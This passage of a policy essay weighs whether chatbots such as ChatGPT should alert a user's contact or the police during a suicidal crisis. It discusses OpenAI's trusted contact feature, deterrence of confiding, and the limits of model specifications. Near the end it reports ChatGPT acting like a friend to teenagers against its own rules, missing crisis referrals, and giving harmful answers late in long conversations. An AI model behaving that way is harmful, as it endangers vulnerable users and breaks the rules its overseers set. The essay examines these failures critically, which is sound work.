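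An adult in crisis may refuse to let a chatbot alert anyone, and it is debatable whether that refusal should count. He may understand that his sister would get a message, yet be unable to weigh that against his life. In a letter quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*, experts wrote that the most acute suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. This is a good reason to give less weight to a refusal made at the worst moment, since the person may soon be glad that somebody called. As with Joe's defibrillator, one possible mistake is much less serious than the other, because an unnecessary message to a sister is only embarrassing, while failing to send a needed one may be fatal.

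That argument doesn't justify sending the police to every suicidal user. An armed officer at the door can frighten or endanger someone who only needed company. Many users demanded in 2025 that OpenAI treat them like adults, and users have some reason to demand this.

### Naming a contact beforehand

The trusted contact feature comes closer to real advance consent than anything else in ChatGPT. An adult chooses one person while well enough to think about it, and that person must accept within a week. The user can read a sample message in advance, and knows that the alert will mention suicide but won't include the conversation. OpenAI advises users to discuss with that person beforehand what support might help. A user who does this has authorised a specific act by a specific company, much as a patient might in a good advance directive.

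The user cannot know how the software and the reviewers will interpret a particular conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. A user who accepts the feature also accepts that risk of error, which is reasonable when the result is a phone call from a friend.

A harder problem is that the user can remove the contact at any time, even during the crisis for which he named her. The freedom to withdraw is part of medical consent, but here it may defeat the purpose of consenting in advance. OpenAI could offer an optional 48-hour delay before a removal takes effect, which would cover most acute crises. Some people would want to bind themselves this way, but the delay should never be the default because others would not, perhaps because they know that a partner they trust today could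 become violent.

The feature does nothing for adults who never open the settings page. ChatGPT could ask every adult once, in an ordinary conversation, whether they want to name someone to be alerted. Users who named no one would then have decided not to, whereas now they may not know the option exists.

### Whether people will stop confiding

Knowing the rule may keep people from talking. William Clark, a judge in the Tarasoff case, dissented partly because he thought patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment, leading to more violence. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats had increased homicides by about 5%. This is some evidence for Clark's view, but it is a single estimate, and people may be less guarded with a chatbot than with a therapist. The ethicist Cansu Canca, however, told Northeastern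 Global News that she doubted any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report to their parents.

If alerts make some users stop confiding in a chatbot, how much that matters depends on how well the alerts work. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people would confide in a chatbot that never told anyone, and 100 of them would get help as a result. If a chatbot with alerts got help for 30% of those who still confided in it, 150 people would get help even if half of the 1,000 stayed silent. But if it got help for only 12%, fewer than 100 people would get help once more than about 17% stopped confiding. Adding alerts would therefore do more harm than good if everyone feared them and the chatbot seldom sent one.

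OpenAI would be deceiving users if it kept the rule secret so that they would go on confiding and it could go on alerting others. The secrecy would not work for long either, because arrests become news, and a user who learns about the rule that way may stop trusting every chatbot, including ones that alert nobody. People who know the rule can still talk about despair, anger or violent thoughts if the company explains that these alone do not lead to a police referral. A precise threshold would probably discourage fewer people than a vague one, though it would also help a careful plotter avoid detection.

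Little is known about what users want. The angry reactions in 2025 came from people who chose to comment, and many of those who would welcome an alert may never say so in public. A survey of people who have been through a suicidal crisis would be more useful than those reactions.

### Model specifications as disclosure

AI companies also publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude. Both are more detailed than anything Tesla tells drivers about its software. They are useful to researchers and regulators, but hardly any users read them, so publishing them cannot show that a particular user understood or accepted the rules in them.

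They also cover only part of the decision rule. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders on its own initiative. But *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's employees can still go to the police. A user who read only the constitution might therefore wrongly conclude that conversations with Claude are confidential. Employees went to the police twice within six weeks, and Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral. In one case, a Florida woman now faces a felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). OpenAI's Model Spec similarly governs what ChatGPT does in the conversation, while OpenAI uses separate software and staff to decide whether to alert anyone.

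Even when a specification applies, training may not make the model follow it. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 bar ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings for them, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person. It also failed to refer them to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might suggest a helpline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. The users who most need the safeguards may also be the most likely to have long conversations.

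The Institute could tell that some of these failures broke OpenAI's own rules only because the company had published those rules. Published specifications therefore help outsiders hold a company to account, as a published safety case would for a self-driving car. To inform users, the company has to put the few facts that matter where users will see them. Many people would ask the chatbot, "Will you tell anyone?" OpenAI and Anthropic should at least make sure the answer covers what their staff might do as well as what the model might do.
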